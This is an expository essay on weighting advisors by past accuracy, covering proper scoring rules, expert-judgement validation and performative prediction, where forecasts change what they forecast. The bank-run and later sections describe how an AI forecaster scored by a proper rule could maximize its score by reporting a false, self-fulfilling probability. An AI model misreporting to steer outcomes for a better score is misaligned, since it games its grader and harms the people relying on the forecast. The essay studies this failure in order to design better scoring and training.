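# Scoring advisors by track record when their advice changes outcomes

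## How past accuracy becomes a weight

Track-record weighting means giving more influence to advisors who have been right before. People often do this informally, as when they learn which columnist to trust on elections or which doctor to call first. Since about 1950, statisticians, economists and computer scientists have developed formulas for it. A grader scores each advisor's past advice, and a formula converts the scores into each advisor's share of influence over the next decision. An AI that takes advice from thousands of people could apply such a formula to all of them.

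An advisor is anyone whose forecast, recommendation or rating a decision-maker uses. The decision-maker is the person or AI that weighs the advice and acts, and the track-record weight is the influence an advisor gets because of past scores. When a decision-maker follows advice, the action changes the situation the advisor described. The advice therefore partly causes the outcome used to score it, and nobody sees what would have happened if the decision-maker had followed the rejected advice instead. Understanding this problem requires starting with the simpler case, in which advice does not affect the outcome. Even in that case, the argument for unequal weights is less one-sided than one might expect.

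### Three kinds of advisor

Forecasters are the easiest advisors to grade. A forecaster puts a probability on an event, and once the date passes, the grader compares that probability with what happened.

Policy advisors recommend actions, such as raising the interest rate or evacuating a town, and the grader looks at how things went afterwards. The grade reflects luck and the decision-maker's other actions as well as the quality of the advice, and it exists only for advice that somebody took.

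Raters judge things that already exist. In AI development, a rater typically reads two answers from a language model and picks the better one, and developers train the model on these choices. No later event shows which raters were right, so whoever grades them needs a substitute for an outcome, such as an expert's verdict or the majority view of the other raters.

When outcomes are years away, graders sometimes use the same substitute to score forecasters. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes a study in which 175 people forecast 11 events. Forecasters' distance from the crowd's consensus on some of the events correlated at 0.44 with their actual error on the others. The measure identified poor forecasters slightly better than strong ones, which is about what one would expect when the consensus is treated as the truth.

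### Scores that make honesty pay

Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability q, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, which goes back to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier on weather forecasts, is the squared error (q − y)², and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Higher is better, and the maximum is zero. A forecaster who says 0.8 gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a log score of −0.22 if the event happens, and 0.64 and −1.61 if it does not. Tournament organisers often add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the Brier score, so it runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 2 for certainty in the wrong outcome, which Atanasov and Himmelstein call reverse clairvoyance.

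Both scores are strictly proper, which means that when the report cannot affect the event, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting exactly what they believe. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the general definition. For example, suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7. If they report q, they expect a Brier penalty of (1 − q)² with probability 0.7 and q² with probability 0.3. The table gives the expected penalty for four possible reports, next to the absolute error |q − y|.

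| Report q | Expected Brier penalty | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports q has an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no report can reduce it. The second is the added penalty for reporting something other than p, so the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports honestly. Under absolute error, a forecaster who thinks the event is more likely than not minimizes the expected penalty by claiming certainty (q = 1).

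The early history is messier than textbooks suggest. In *Convexity and incentive design*, Border finds Brier's argument hard to follow. Border credits I. J. Good with proving in 1951 that the log score is strictly proper, and notes that John McCarthy published a more general result in 1956 without a proof.

Brier and log scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.999 to something that then fails to happen, the Brier penalty is about 1, four times the penalty for a forecast of 0.5. The log score is −6.9, ten times the penalty for 0.5. If the forecaster was completely certain, the log score is minus infinity, so a decision-maker who builds weights from log scores will never again listen to an advisor who was once certain and wrong.

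A good score depends on both calibration and sharpness. Calibration means that events to which a forecaster gives 30% happen about 30% of the time. Sharpness, sometimes called discrimination or resolution, means that the forecasts separate the occasions when the event happens from those when it does not. If a river floods on one day in ten, a forecaster who says 0.1 every morning is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, with an average Brier score of 0.09. Suppose another forecaster says 0.5 on a fifth of the mornings and 0 on the rest, and floods come on half of the 0.5 days and on no others. That forecaster is just as well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.05, entirely because the forecasts are sharper.

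Raw averages also penalize people who take on hard questions. The usual correction, which Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, is to subtract the average score of everyone who answered the same question from each person's score, then divide by the spread of those scores. More elaborate models adapted from educational testing estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates good forecasters from bad ones.

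### Turning scores into weights

Suppose several judges answer a yes-or-no question, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the decision-maker knows how often each judge is right. A judge with accuracy 0.9 is nine times as likely to say yes when the truth is yes as when it is no. For a judge with accuracy 0.6, the ratio is only one and a half. If the judges err independently, the decision-maker can use Bayes' rule to combine their answers by multiplying these ratios, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. Each judge's answer should therefore get the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's accuracy, and the decision-maker should choose the side with the greater total weight.

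Weight rises more steeply with accuracy than most people would guess. A judge with accuracy 0.9 gets a weight of ln 9 = 2.20, while one with accuracy 0.6 gets ln 1.5 = 0.41. Five judges at 0.6 have a combined weight of 2.03, so a single judge at 0.9 narrowly outweighs them. If that judge says yes and all five say no, the probability of yes is 0.54. Six judges at 0.6 would outweigh the one at 0.9. A judge at 0.5 gets zero weight, and one who is reliably wrong gets a negative weight, because the decision-maker can still learn from that judge's answers by reversing them.

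The formula assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If the five mediocre judges all read the same newspaper, their five votes carry the information of one, and the probability of yes in the example rises from 0.54 to 0.86. The formula also requires the judges' true accuracies, which nobody knows. Using the raw record would give a judge who has been right ten times out of ten an infinite weight. A common fix is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every judge's record, which lowers that judge's weight to ln 11, or 2.40.

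Multiplicative updating does not require known accuracies. The decision-maker gives all advisors equal weight at the start and, after each round, multiplies each weight by a factor that is smaller the worse the advisor did. With the log score, the natural factor is the probability the advisor gave to what happened. If one advisor gave it 0.8 and another 0.4, their weights are in a ratio of 2 to 1 after one round and 8 to 1 after three such rounds. This version is Bayes' rule again, applied to which advisor has the right model of the world. Other versions add a tuning parameter, called a learning rate, that makes the weights diverge more slowly so that an early run of luck has less effect on them.

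In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) proved how well an algorithm from this family can do without assuming anything about where the outcomes come from. Each day N experts give a number between 0 and 1, the algorithm combines them into its own number, and then an outcome arrives, possibly chosen by an adversary to do as much damage as possible. Over T days the algorithm's total loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most √(T·ln(N + 1)/2) + log₂(N + 1)/2. Over 1,000 days, this bound is about 36 extra mistakes with ten experts and about 64 with 1,000 experts. Adding experts raises the bound slowly because it grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The number of days matters more. With ten experts, the bound is nearly 13 extra mistakes over 100 days, which is a much larger proportion than 36 over 1,000.

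Loss in that theorem is the absolute error, the improper measure from the table. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues chose it because it equals the chance of a mistake when the algorithm flips a biased coin to decide. That choice does no harm when the "experts" are computer programs, but people who want more weight could respond to it by exaggerating.

The two methods also serve different purposes. Log-odds weights pool evidence, so the group can be more accurate than its best member. For example, three independent judges who are each right 90% of the time are right 97% of the time when they vote by majority. Multiplicative updating guarantees only that the result will be close to that of whichever single advisor turns out to be best.

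### How much weighting gains when advice changes nothing

The longest-running test, from engineering and public health, is Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s. It asks experts for ranges as well as best guesses. Along with the questions that matter, each expert answers perhaps ten calibration questions from the same field, whose true answers the analysts know or will soon know. Colson and Cooke explain the scoring in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss by as much as this one did, so an expert whose 90% ranges miss seven answers out of ten scores close to zero. Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their statistical accuracy is below a cut-off.

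The cut-off removes many experts. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Reputation doesn't help much in finding the accurate ones. Cooke writes in the magazine *Resources* that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected correlations that point the same way. One study found no relation between accuracy and a scientist's h-index, a count based on citations, and in Philip Tetlock's data on political experts, the more famous ones tended to be more overconfident.

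It is hard to test whether the weights help, because people consult experts when the answers will not be known soon. Analysts therefore hold back some of the calibration questions. With ten questions, they compute weights from eight and test them on the other two, repeating this for all 45 possible pairs. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies tested this way. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the set to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights won in 42. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least 42 of the 49 studies about twice in ten million tries.

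Weighted combinations scored higher overall than equal weights because their ranges were much narrower, although equal weights did a little better on statistical accuracy alone, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. The size of the weighted combinations' advantage depended mainly on whether the panel included a very good expert. Where the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, the weighted combination's overall score was about 2.1 times that of equal weights, and elsewhere it was about 1.2 times.

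Cooke invented the method and is an author of both validation papers, and earlier checks by other researchers were less favorable. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time from 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which is well within chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but none when they used 40. Colson and Cooke reply that removing single questions biases the test against performance weights, because removing a question on which an expert did badly raises that expert's weight for that same question. They also found large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and the published ones. Their reply is good but doesn't settle the matter, because the newer studies were also better funded and more uniform than the older ones, so part of the improvement may be due to better panels.

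The usual way to get a single best guess from several experts is to average their middle estimates. Most of the improvement over this comes from asking for ranges and pooling the whole distributions, rather than from weighting experts by track record. Cooke and colleagues found that the plain average gave errors 1.65 times as large as the middle of the performance-weighted distribution and 1.46 times as large as the middle of an equally weighted one, so the weights reduce the error by a further eighth or so. In one exercise, 48 experts guessed how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, while the pooled distributions came out close to 200 with or without performance weights. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, gives another reason to distrust the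 plain average. Experts' errors appear to be so fat-tailed, with so many enormous misses, that averaging more of them may not converge.

Weighting experts by past accuracy works only if good scores reflect more than luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling answers at random among the members of each panel. If good scores were luck, experts in the shuffled panels would differ as much as those in the real ones. The real panels showed far larger differences, with odds against chance of between a million and a trillion to one.

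Forecasting tournaments show the same thing less dramatically. The best-known data come from the Good Judgment Project, which won a contest run by the US intelligence community's research agency by finding "superforecasters", roughly the top 2% of several thousand volunteers. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that when researchers randomly split the questions of 515 forecasters in two, accuracy on one half correlated at 0.75 with accuracy on the other. From one season to the next, however, leaderboard ranks correlated at only 0.37 and 0.44, and in prediction markets, where the score is money earned, at 0.25 and 0.18. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 and reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status the following year. The range of these results suggests that persistence depends a good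 deal on the scoring method and on which forecasters are included. At a correlation of 0.4, a forecaster who finished well above the average should be expected to keep less than half of that lead, so a weight based on last season's score without adjustment is too large.

Building a track record is also slow. The superforecasters earned their title over seasons that each lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. Short tests may be a faster alternative. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an essay on work led by Himmelstein at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that one such test predicts more than 60% of the variation in forecasting performance in other settings.

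It is less settled whether to drop the weaker advisors altogether. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared polls with markets and concluded that managers should pick small, select crowds for both. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, an analysis of the forecasting site Metaculus, instead suggests that someone choosing between a large crowd and a few accomplished forecasters should consider the crowd. The number of forecasters on a question does not seem to matter much in itself, since its correlation with the Brier score in that analysis was only −0.08. The answer probably depends on how long the track records are, because a decision-maker with only a dozen resolved questions is mostly selecting for luck, while hundreds are enough to tell who is good.

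### The assumption that nobody can influence the event

In all of these tests, the forecasts had no effect on the outcomes. The beef samples had been through the laboratory before anyone guessed at the result, and no foreign government changed course because of a tournament volunteer's forecast. McCarthy made this condition explicit in his 1956 paper. As Boeken and colleagues quote it, his fourth assumption was that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the predicted event.

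The assumption that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome was harmless in McCarthy's example, which was weather forecasting. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) looked back on the problem as one of paying a weatherman so that he reports his actual probabilities. The letter goes on to a harder case, a business whose results depend on both an owner and a contractor. McCarthy expected theorems showing that, in general, no contract can get the two of them to do as well as a single person would. An advisor and a decision-maker who jointly produce an outcome are in much the same position.

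The assumption can fail in three ways.

1. Advice changes the outcome. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policy makers to impose social distancing, after which cases stay low and the forecast looks wrong. In the formula p(1 − p) + (q − p)², the belief p was a fixed number. Here p moves when q does, and the proof that honesty pays no longer goes through. Sometimes no forecast at all would survive people's reaction to it.

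2. Unfollowed advice goes untested. An advisor may say what will happen under each of several actions, but the decision-maker takes only one. Whatever the advisor said about the others has no outcome to meet, and it can be wildly wrong without costing anything.

3. Advisors anticipate both. An advisor who knows that the report will help to choose the action, and that only the chosen action will produce a grade, has a reason to shade the report. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) puts the danger plainly: a predictor can influence which action the decision-maker takes by misreporting some of the predictions.

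A flood barrier across a river mouth is an example that combines all three. Each time a storm comes in, an AI decides whether to close the barrier, and two advisors report to it. Advisor A puts the risk of a flood at 0.8 if the barrier stays open and 0.1 if it closes. Advisor B puts the risk at 0.1 either way, which implies that closing the barrier is pointless. A's numbers are the true probabilities, but the AI has no way of knowing that when it decides. It has the advisors' past scores, and after the storm it sees only the outcome under the position it chose, which it uses to set their new weights.

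## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A performative forecast changes the probability of the event it is about. Let q be the forecaster's report and f(q) the true probability of the event once people have heard the report and reacted. When nobody can influence the event, f is flat. The chance of rain, for example, is the same whether the forecast is 0.9 or 0.1. If f slopes upward, a higher report makes the event more likely, so the forecast is partly self-fulfilling. A downward slope makes the forecast partly self-defeating, as when a warning leads people to avert the harm. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives an everyday example of each. Users click on whatever a recommendation system ranks highly, which confirms the ranking, while drivers who follow a traffic forecast jam the recommended road.

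*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the debate over such forecasts to a 1928 thesis by Oskar Morgenstern, who held that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it wrong. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in 1948. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied to Morgenstern with a study of price forecasts, and Herbert Simon replied with a study of election forecasts, which can draw voters toward the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), all three argued that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes.

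### When a correct forecast exists

Such a prediction is a fixed point, a report q for which f(q) = q. The 1954 argument depends on f having no jumps. Since f(q) is a probability, f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1. A continuous curve that starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it must meet it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts over any finite number of outcomes. There may be several fixed points, but there is exactly one if the absolute slope of f never exceeds some limit smaller than 1.

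However, officials often act only when a forecast crosses a threshold, and f jumps at that point. Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which officials impose social distancing if and only if the forecast probability of a wave exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents the wave. A wave then occurs exactly when the forecast is one half or lower, so every forecast is wrong by at least 0.5.

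The flood barrier has the same problem if the AI closes it whenever a single forecast exceeds 0.5. A forecast of 0.8 closes the barrier and cuts the risk to 0.1, while a forecast of 0.1 leaves it open and the risk at 0.8. If the AI instead closed the barrier with probability q, where q is the forecast, the risk would be 0.8 − 0.7q. There would then be a fixed point, since a forecast of about 0.47 would be correct. But this would be a bad way to run a flood barrier, because the AI could keep the risk at 0.1 by always closing it.

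Thresholds are common in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses the example of public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. The paper cites evidence that the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cut-off.

Forecasters can sometimes avoid the problem by predicting only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasts with horizons so short that new restrictions would hardly have affected the numbers yet. That works for next week's case counts, but most policy advice is about outcomes that the policy is meant to change.

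### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought the problem into machine learning, under the name performative prediction. They distinguished two senses in which a model might be good. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have had a lower loss on the data that arrived after its deployment. It is performatively optimal if no other model, had it been deployed instead, would have had a lower loss on the data that then arrived. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, for a single probability graded by a strictly proper scoring rule, a stable forecast is the same as a fixed point.

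An election with a mild bandwagon effect illustrates the difference. Suppose a candidate's chance of winning is f(q) = 0.64 + 0.2q, where q is the forecast, so each extra percentage point in the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the true chance. The only fixed point is 0.8. A forecaster can find it by retraining, which means repeatedly reporting how often such candidates won after the previous forecast. Starting from 0.5, the reports go to 0.74, 0.788 and 0.798, and converge to 0.8.

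A forecast of 0.8 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.16. If the forecaster reports 0.9 instead, the true chance rises to 0.82 and the expected penalty falls to 0.154, the lowest possible. This optimal forecast is wrong by eight percentage points, but it scores better than the correct one because it makes the election more predictable. Retraining never reaches it, because each round fits the forecast to existing data without accounting for how a different forecast would have changed those data.

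The 2020 theorem, which Farina and Perdomo restate, guarantees that retraining reaches a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the model's influence on the data is weak. For a single probability under the Brier score, the influence is weak if the absolute value of f's slope never exceeds some constant less than 1. If the influence is stronger, retraining can fail. In the epidemic example, a forecaster who fits each report to the latest round alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

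Work since 2025 has removed most of these restrictions by letting the forecaster randomize. Perdomo proved that a randomized forecaster can always learn to be calibrated, however sharply people react. Farina and Perdomo extended the idea from single outcomes to whole data sets. They start with any learning algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, the kind of guarantee that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved. A random choice among all the models the algorithm has produced so far is approximately stable, and the approximation improves with more rounds. This holds however people respond. A single stable model may not exist, and even when one must exist, finding it can be PPAD-hard if predictions strongly influence outcomes, which means that no fast general method is known.

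Randomization achieves less than it seems to. In the epidemic example, if a forecaster fits each report to the whole history instead of the latest round, the forecasts approach one half. Officials then act about half the time, a wave comes about half the time, and the forecasts are right on average. Yet anyone who knew the officials' rule could have predicted each outcome with certainty from the forecast.

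Perdomo gives an example in which calibrated forecasts get nearly the worst possible score. The event's true probability is the report plus 0.01 if the report is at most 0.5, and the report minus 0.01 otherwise. A forecaster who randomizes between 0.5 and a number slightly above it can be arbitrarily close to calibrated, but has an expected Brier penalty of about 0.25. Reporting 0 or 1 would reduce the expected penalty to 0.01.

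Researchers disagree about what to conclude from such examples. Perdomo concludes that good forecasts should steer events as well as match them. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) accordingly looks for conditions for computing the optimal model directly, and a later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), treats stability mainly as an easier substitute for optimality. Oesterheld and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that an expert who shifts the outcome to get a better score is manipulating it. Their view seems safer for grading advisors. A decision-maker who is told that an event has a 0.9 probability needs that to be about right, and has no reason to value predictability in elections, epidemics or floods for its own sake.

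Hardt takes a different approach to strong influence and studies what retraining finds when part of the outcome does not depend on the model. In one example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and shows videos with high predictions more prominently. Actual watch time is the video's own appeal plus β times the prediction. If β is 2, ordinary retraining diverges. Hardt proves that adding a large enough penalty on big predictions (regularization) to the training objective makes retraining converge to predictions proportional to the videos' own appeal.

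The predictions then rank the videos correctly but understate watch time. With β = 2 and a penalty coefficient of 4, each prediction settles at a third of the video's own appeal, and actual watch time is five times the prediction. The ranking can also be wrong if the platform's influence varies from video to video. Oesterheld and colleagues reject regularization for eliciting probabilities for a related reason. A regularized score is improper, so it would reward false reports even where forecasts have no influence.

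### The bank run

The case that Oesterheld and colleagues use to illustrate multiple fixed points also shows what a proper score can reward. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability after a report of q is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

The bracketed product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the three honest forecasts. The AI receives a quadratic score, which for two outcomes equals 1 minus twice the Brier penalty, so higher is better.

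| Reported chance of a run | True chance after the report | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Reporting that a run is certain earns the best score, even though the bank still survives about one time in twenty. This false report makes a run more than nine times as likely as an honest report of 0.1 would. An AI could choose it just to maximize its score, without any aim of harming the bank. The score of 0.89 corresponds to an average Brier penalty of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9. A decision-maker who compared two newspapers' track records over many such banks would give more weight to the one that caused the runs.

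The log score penalizes false certainty heavily, but it does not prevent this. The best report under the log score is about 0.97, after which the chance of a run is 0.94.

Retraining would lead to a calibrated forecast here, but not necessarily a harmless one. If the first report is 0.5, the true chance is 0.476, and later reports fall until they settle at 0.1. If the first report is 0.7, the true chance is 0.718, and later reports rise until they settle at 0.9. Both final forecasts get the same score, so the decision-maker could not tell from a track record which newspaper had done the bank more harm.

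### How far the best-scoring report can be from the truth

The penalty formula from the first section shows why honesty stops being optimal when a forecast is performative. The expected Brier penalty is then f(q)(1 − f(q)) + (q − f(q))². At a fixed point the second term is zero, and it stays very close to zero if the report changes slightly, because the error is squared. But the report now also affects the first term, the event's own uncertainty, which changes at the rate f′(q)(1 − 2q), where f′ is the slope of f. The forecaster can therefore lower the expected penalty by moving the report slightly in one direction, unless the report has no influence at that point or the probability is exactly one half.

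Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of strictly proper scores, if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability is zero that an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 is a fixed point. They also show that weak influence does not guarantee honest reporting. For every strictly proper score, there are situations in which people dampen the forecast's effect and only one honest forecast exists, but another report scores better.

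How large the error can be depends on three quantities. The first, L_f, is the Lipschitz constant of f, meaning its steepest slope. The other two describe the scoring rule. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the event has probability p. Every proper score has a convex G, which means that it curves upward, so honest forecasters score better on more predictable events. The steepest slope of G is L_G, and its least curvature, known as its strong convexity, is γ. The distance between the optimal report and the truth is then at most

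L_f · L_G / γ.

A large L_G means that making the event more predictable raises the score a lot, while a large γ means that misreporting lowers it a lot. For two outcomes under the Brier score, the bound is half of L_f. In the election example the slope was 0.2, so the bound was ten percentage points, and the optimal report was off by eight.

When advisors are weighted by track record, those the decision-maker trusts most have the strongest incentive to misreport, because their reports affect the outcome most. Suppose the decision-maker takes a weighted average of many advisors' reports, and the outcome responds to the average with a slope of 0.5. For an advisor with 2% of the weight, the outcome responds to their own report with a slope of 0.01, and the best-scoring misreport is off by at most half a percentage point. If a good record raises the advisor's weight to 60%, the slope rises to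 0.3 and the limit to 15 points. Consistent with this, prices in a prediction-market model by Oesterheld and colleagues are close to fixed points when each trader has little weight.

For events with two outcomes, the decision-maker can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues construct such rules from exponential functions, which keep G's slope small relative to its curvature at every probability. However, these rules make the stakes very uneven. A human expert might stand to gain or lose millions of dollars on a forecast near two thirds but only a few cents on one near one half, and an AI trained this way might never learn to forecast well near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule this accurate has uneven stakes, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

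With three or more outcomes, every proper scoring rule leaves some error in the worst case. When the forecast's influence is small, the smallest error bound that any rule can guarantee is at least proportional to L_f. Even with two outcomes, a forecaster who faces several fixed points has a preference among them. Because G is convex, the best-scoring fixed point is always the highest or the lowest, regardless of the decision-maker's interests.

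Simulations in the same paper estimate typical errors under the Brier score. With two outcomes and a straight-line f, the bound was tight for slopes up to 0.5. A forecaster with that much influence, at a slope of 0.5, could therefore report a probability up to about 25 percentage points from the truth. The worst error shrank at steeper slopes, because the outcome follows the forecast so closely that most reports come nearly true.

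For five outcomes, the researchers generated 1,000 random response functions and solved 948 of them. The distance between the optimal report and the truth (the square root of the summed squared errors) averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. The strength of the forecaster's influence correlated only loosely with this distance, at 0.31. These are toy models, and nobody knows whether real responses resemble random matrices, but they suggest that an advisor with real influence could gain by misreporting in ordinary cases as well as contrived ones.

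One remedy is to change what the forecaster optimizes. A training procedure can hold the outcome's probability fixed while it adjusts the forecast, then update the probability and repeat. This rewards the forecaster for matching the outcome but not for changing it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, several procedures of this kind lead to fixed points, where the forecast equals the probability that results from it. A developer can train an AI predictor this way, but a human advisor who wants a higher weight will still consider both the forecast and its effects.

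### Audits

A decision-maker could also investigate advisors and punish those who misreport. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an expert who receives a proper score but risks a fine for failing an audit. The further the report is from the event's original probability, the more likely the expert is to fail.

Chan considers two ways the public might react. Under drift, the true probability moves toward the report, as in the election example. Under reversion, a confident forecast makes the event less certain, for instance because a favorite's supporters stay home. Chan proves that in both cases no strictly proper score makes reporting p optimal, however large the fine, unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1.

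Larger fines reduce the error but do not eliminate it. In the election example, suppose the chance of failing an audit is the squared distance between the report and 0.8. The best report is then 0.9 without audits, about 0.84 with a fine equal to the largest possible Brier penalty, and about 0.806 with a fine ten times as large. A small lie remains worthwhile because the expected fine grows with the square of the lie's size, while the gain from influencing the outcome grows in proportion to its size.

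Honesty becomes optimal if the expert gets a fixed salary instead of a score, because the expert then only has to minimize the fine. But this nearly abandons track-record weighting, since an advisor whose reward doesn't depend on the outcome has no track record in the usual sense. The audit also requires someone who can find out the true probability, or at least recognize a report that is far from it. Chan concedes that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one, and that nobody knows how to fine an algorithm.

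The original probability, p, may also be the wrong standard, because a decision-maker usually needs to know the probability after the expert has spoken. Under Chan's reversion model, if p is 0.9 and the expert reports 0.9, the true probability becomes 0.644. An audit that compares reports with p would clear this expert and penalize one who had allowed for the public's reaction.

### A separate forecast for each action

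The barrier had no correct forecast because a single number had to cover both its open and closed positions. Advisor A avoids this by giving one number for each position, and both remain correct whatever the AI does after hearing them. A set of forecasts, one for each possible action, is called a conditional forecast. In the epidemic example, the correct conditional forecast is that a wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it. The climate projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly give a separate temperature path for each of several pollution scenarios.

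Boeken and colleagues prove exactly when this repair is guaranteed to work. Their condition uses a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly influences. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome, then the chance of the outcome given the action does not depend on the forecast, so exactly one conditional forecast is correct. If the diagram does not guarantee this independence, at least one situation consistent with it has no correct conditional forecast, although others may have one.

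The condition fails when a forecast affects the outcome other than through the decision it informs. Suppose a regulator asks how likely a bank is to fail with an emergency loan and without one. If the answer leaks, depositors may panic and withdraw their money whatever the regulator decides. Similarly, a team that hears it has a 10% chance of meeting its deadline, with or without extra staff, may lose morale and stop trying. In such cases the forecast for each action is performative, and the difficulties with fixed points and incentives return.

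The regulator could keep the forecast secret so that depositors can't react to it. Alternatively, the advisor could give four forecasts, one for each combination of loan or no loan and panic or no panic. This makes the forecasts well defined again if the report affects the outcome only through the loan and the panic. But the regulator chooses only the loan, so it still has to estimate how likely a panic is, which depends on what the advisor publishes.

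A hidden common cause is harder to spot because the forecast need not affect anyone except the decision-maker. Suppose an operator who can see the water sometimes closes the barrier against the AI's decision. When the operator closes it despite a low forecast, they have probably seen something alarming. Floods are more common on those days than on days when the barrier closes because the forecast is high. The observed risk with a closed barrier therefore varies with the forecast, even if the forecast has no effect on the water.

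Where the condition holds, retraining also no longer creates a feedback loop. Boeken and colleagues show that a forecaster who fits conditional forecasts to enough data gets the right probability for every action that occurs. A new forecast may change how often the barrier closes, but it doesn't change the risk of a flood with the barrier open or closed, so the next round of data leads to the same probabilities. An advisor may still not report this unique correct answer, because ordinary proper scores can reward false conditional forecasts.

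## Being right and being useful

Even if every advisor reports honestly, the decision-maker must still choose what to grade. Headline accuracy is how well an advisor's stated forecast matched events. Conditional accuracy is how well their forecast for each action matches what happens when the decision-maker takes that action. Benefit is how much better things went because the decision-maker heard the advice. Once people act on advice, these measures can rank the same advisors in opposite orders.

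In the flood barrier example, A correctly forecasts a flood probability of 0.8 if the barrier is open and 0.1 if it is closed. B forecasts 0.1 either way, which is wrong for the open barrier. The AI heeds A and closes the barrier, so floods come in 10% of such storms. If the grader scores A on its warning of 0.8, A's expected Brier penalty is 0.1 × 0.2² + 0.9 × 0.8² = 0.58. B's expected penalty is only 0.09, although following B would have left the barrier open and led to floods in 80% of storms.

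Grading only the forecasts for a closed barrier stops penalizing A unfairly, but it doesn't reveal B's mistake. Both advisors said 0.1 for a closed barrier, so both get 0.09. They disagree only about the open barrier, which nobody observed. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right for every action that has some chance of following it, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the remaining actions. B's forecast is observationally correct as long as the AI is certain to close the barrier.

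A third advisor, C, exaggerates both risks, putting them at 0.9 and 0.3, but still implies that the AI should close the barrier.

| Advisor | Forecast if open | Forecast if closed | Penalty for the headline (open) forecast | Penalty for the closed forecast | Floods per 100 storms if the AI follows the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 10 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 80 |
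| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 10 |

B beats C on both kinds of accuracy, but in every 100 storms, following C would prevent 70 floods that following B would not.

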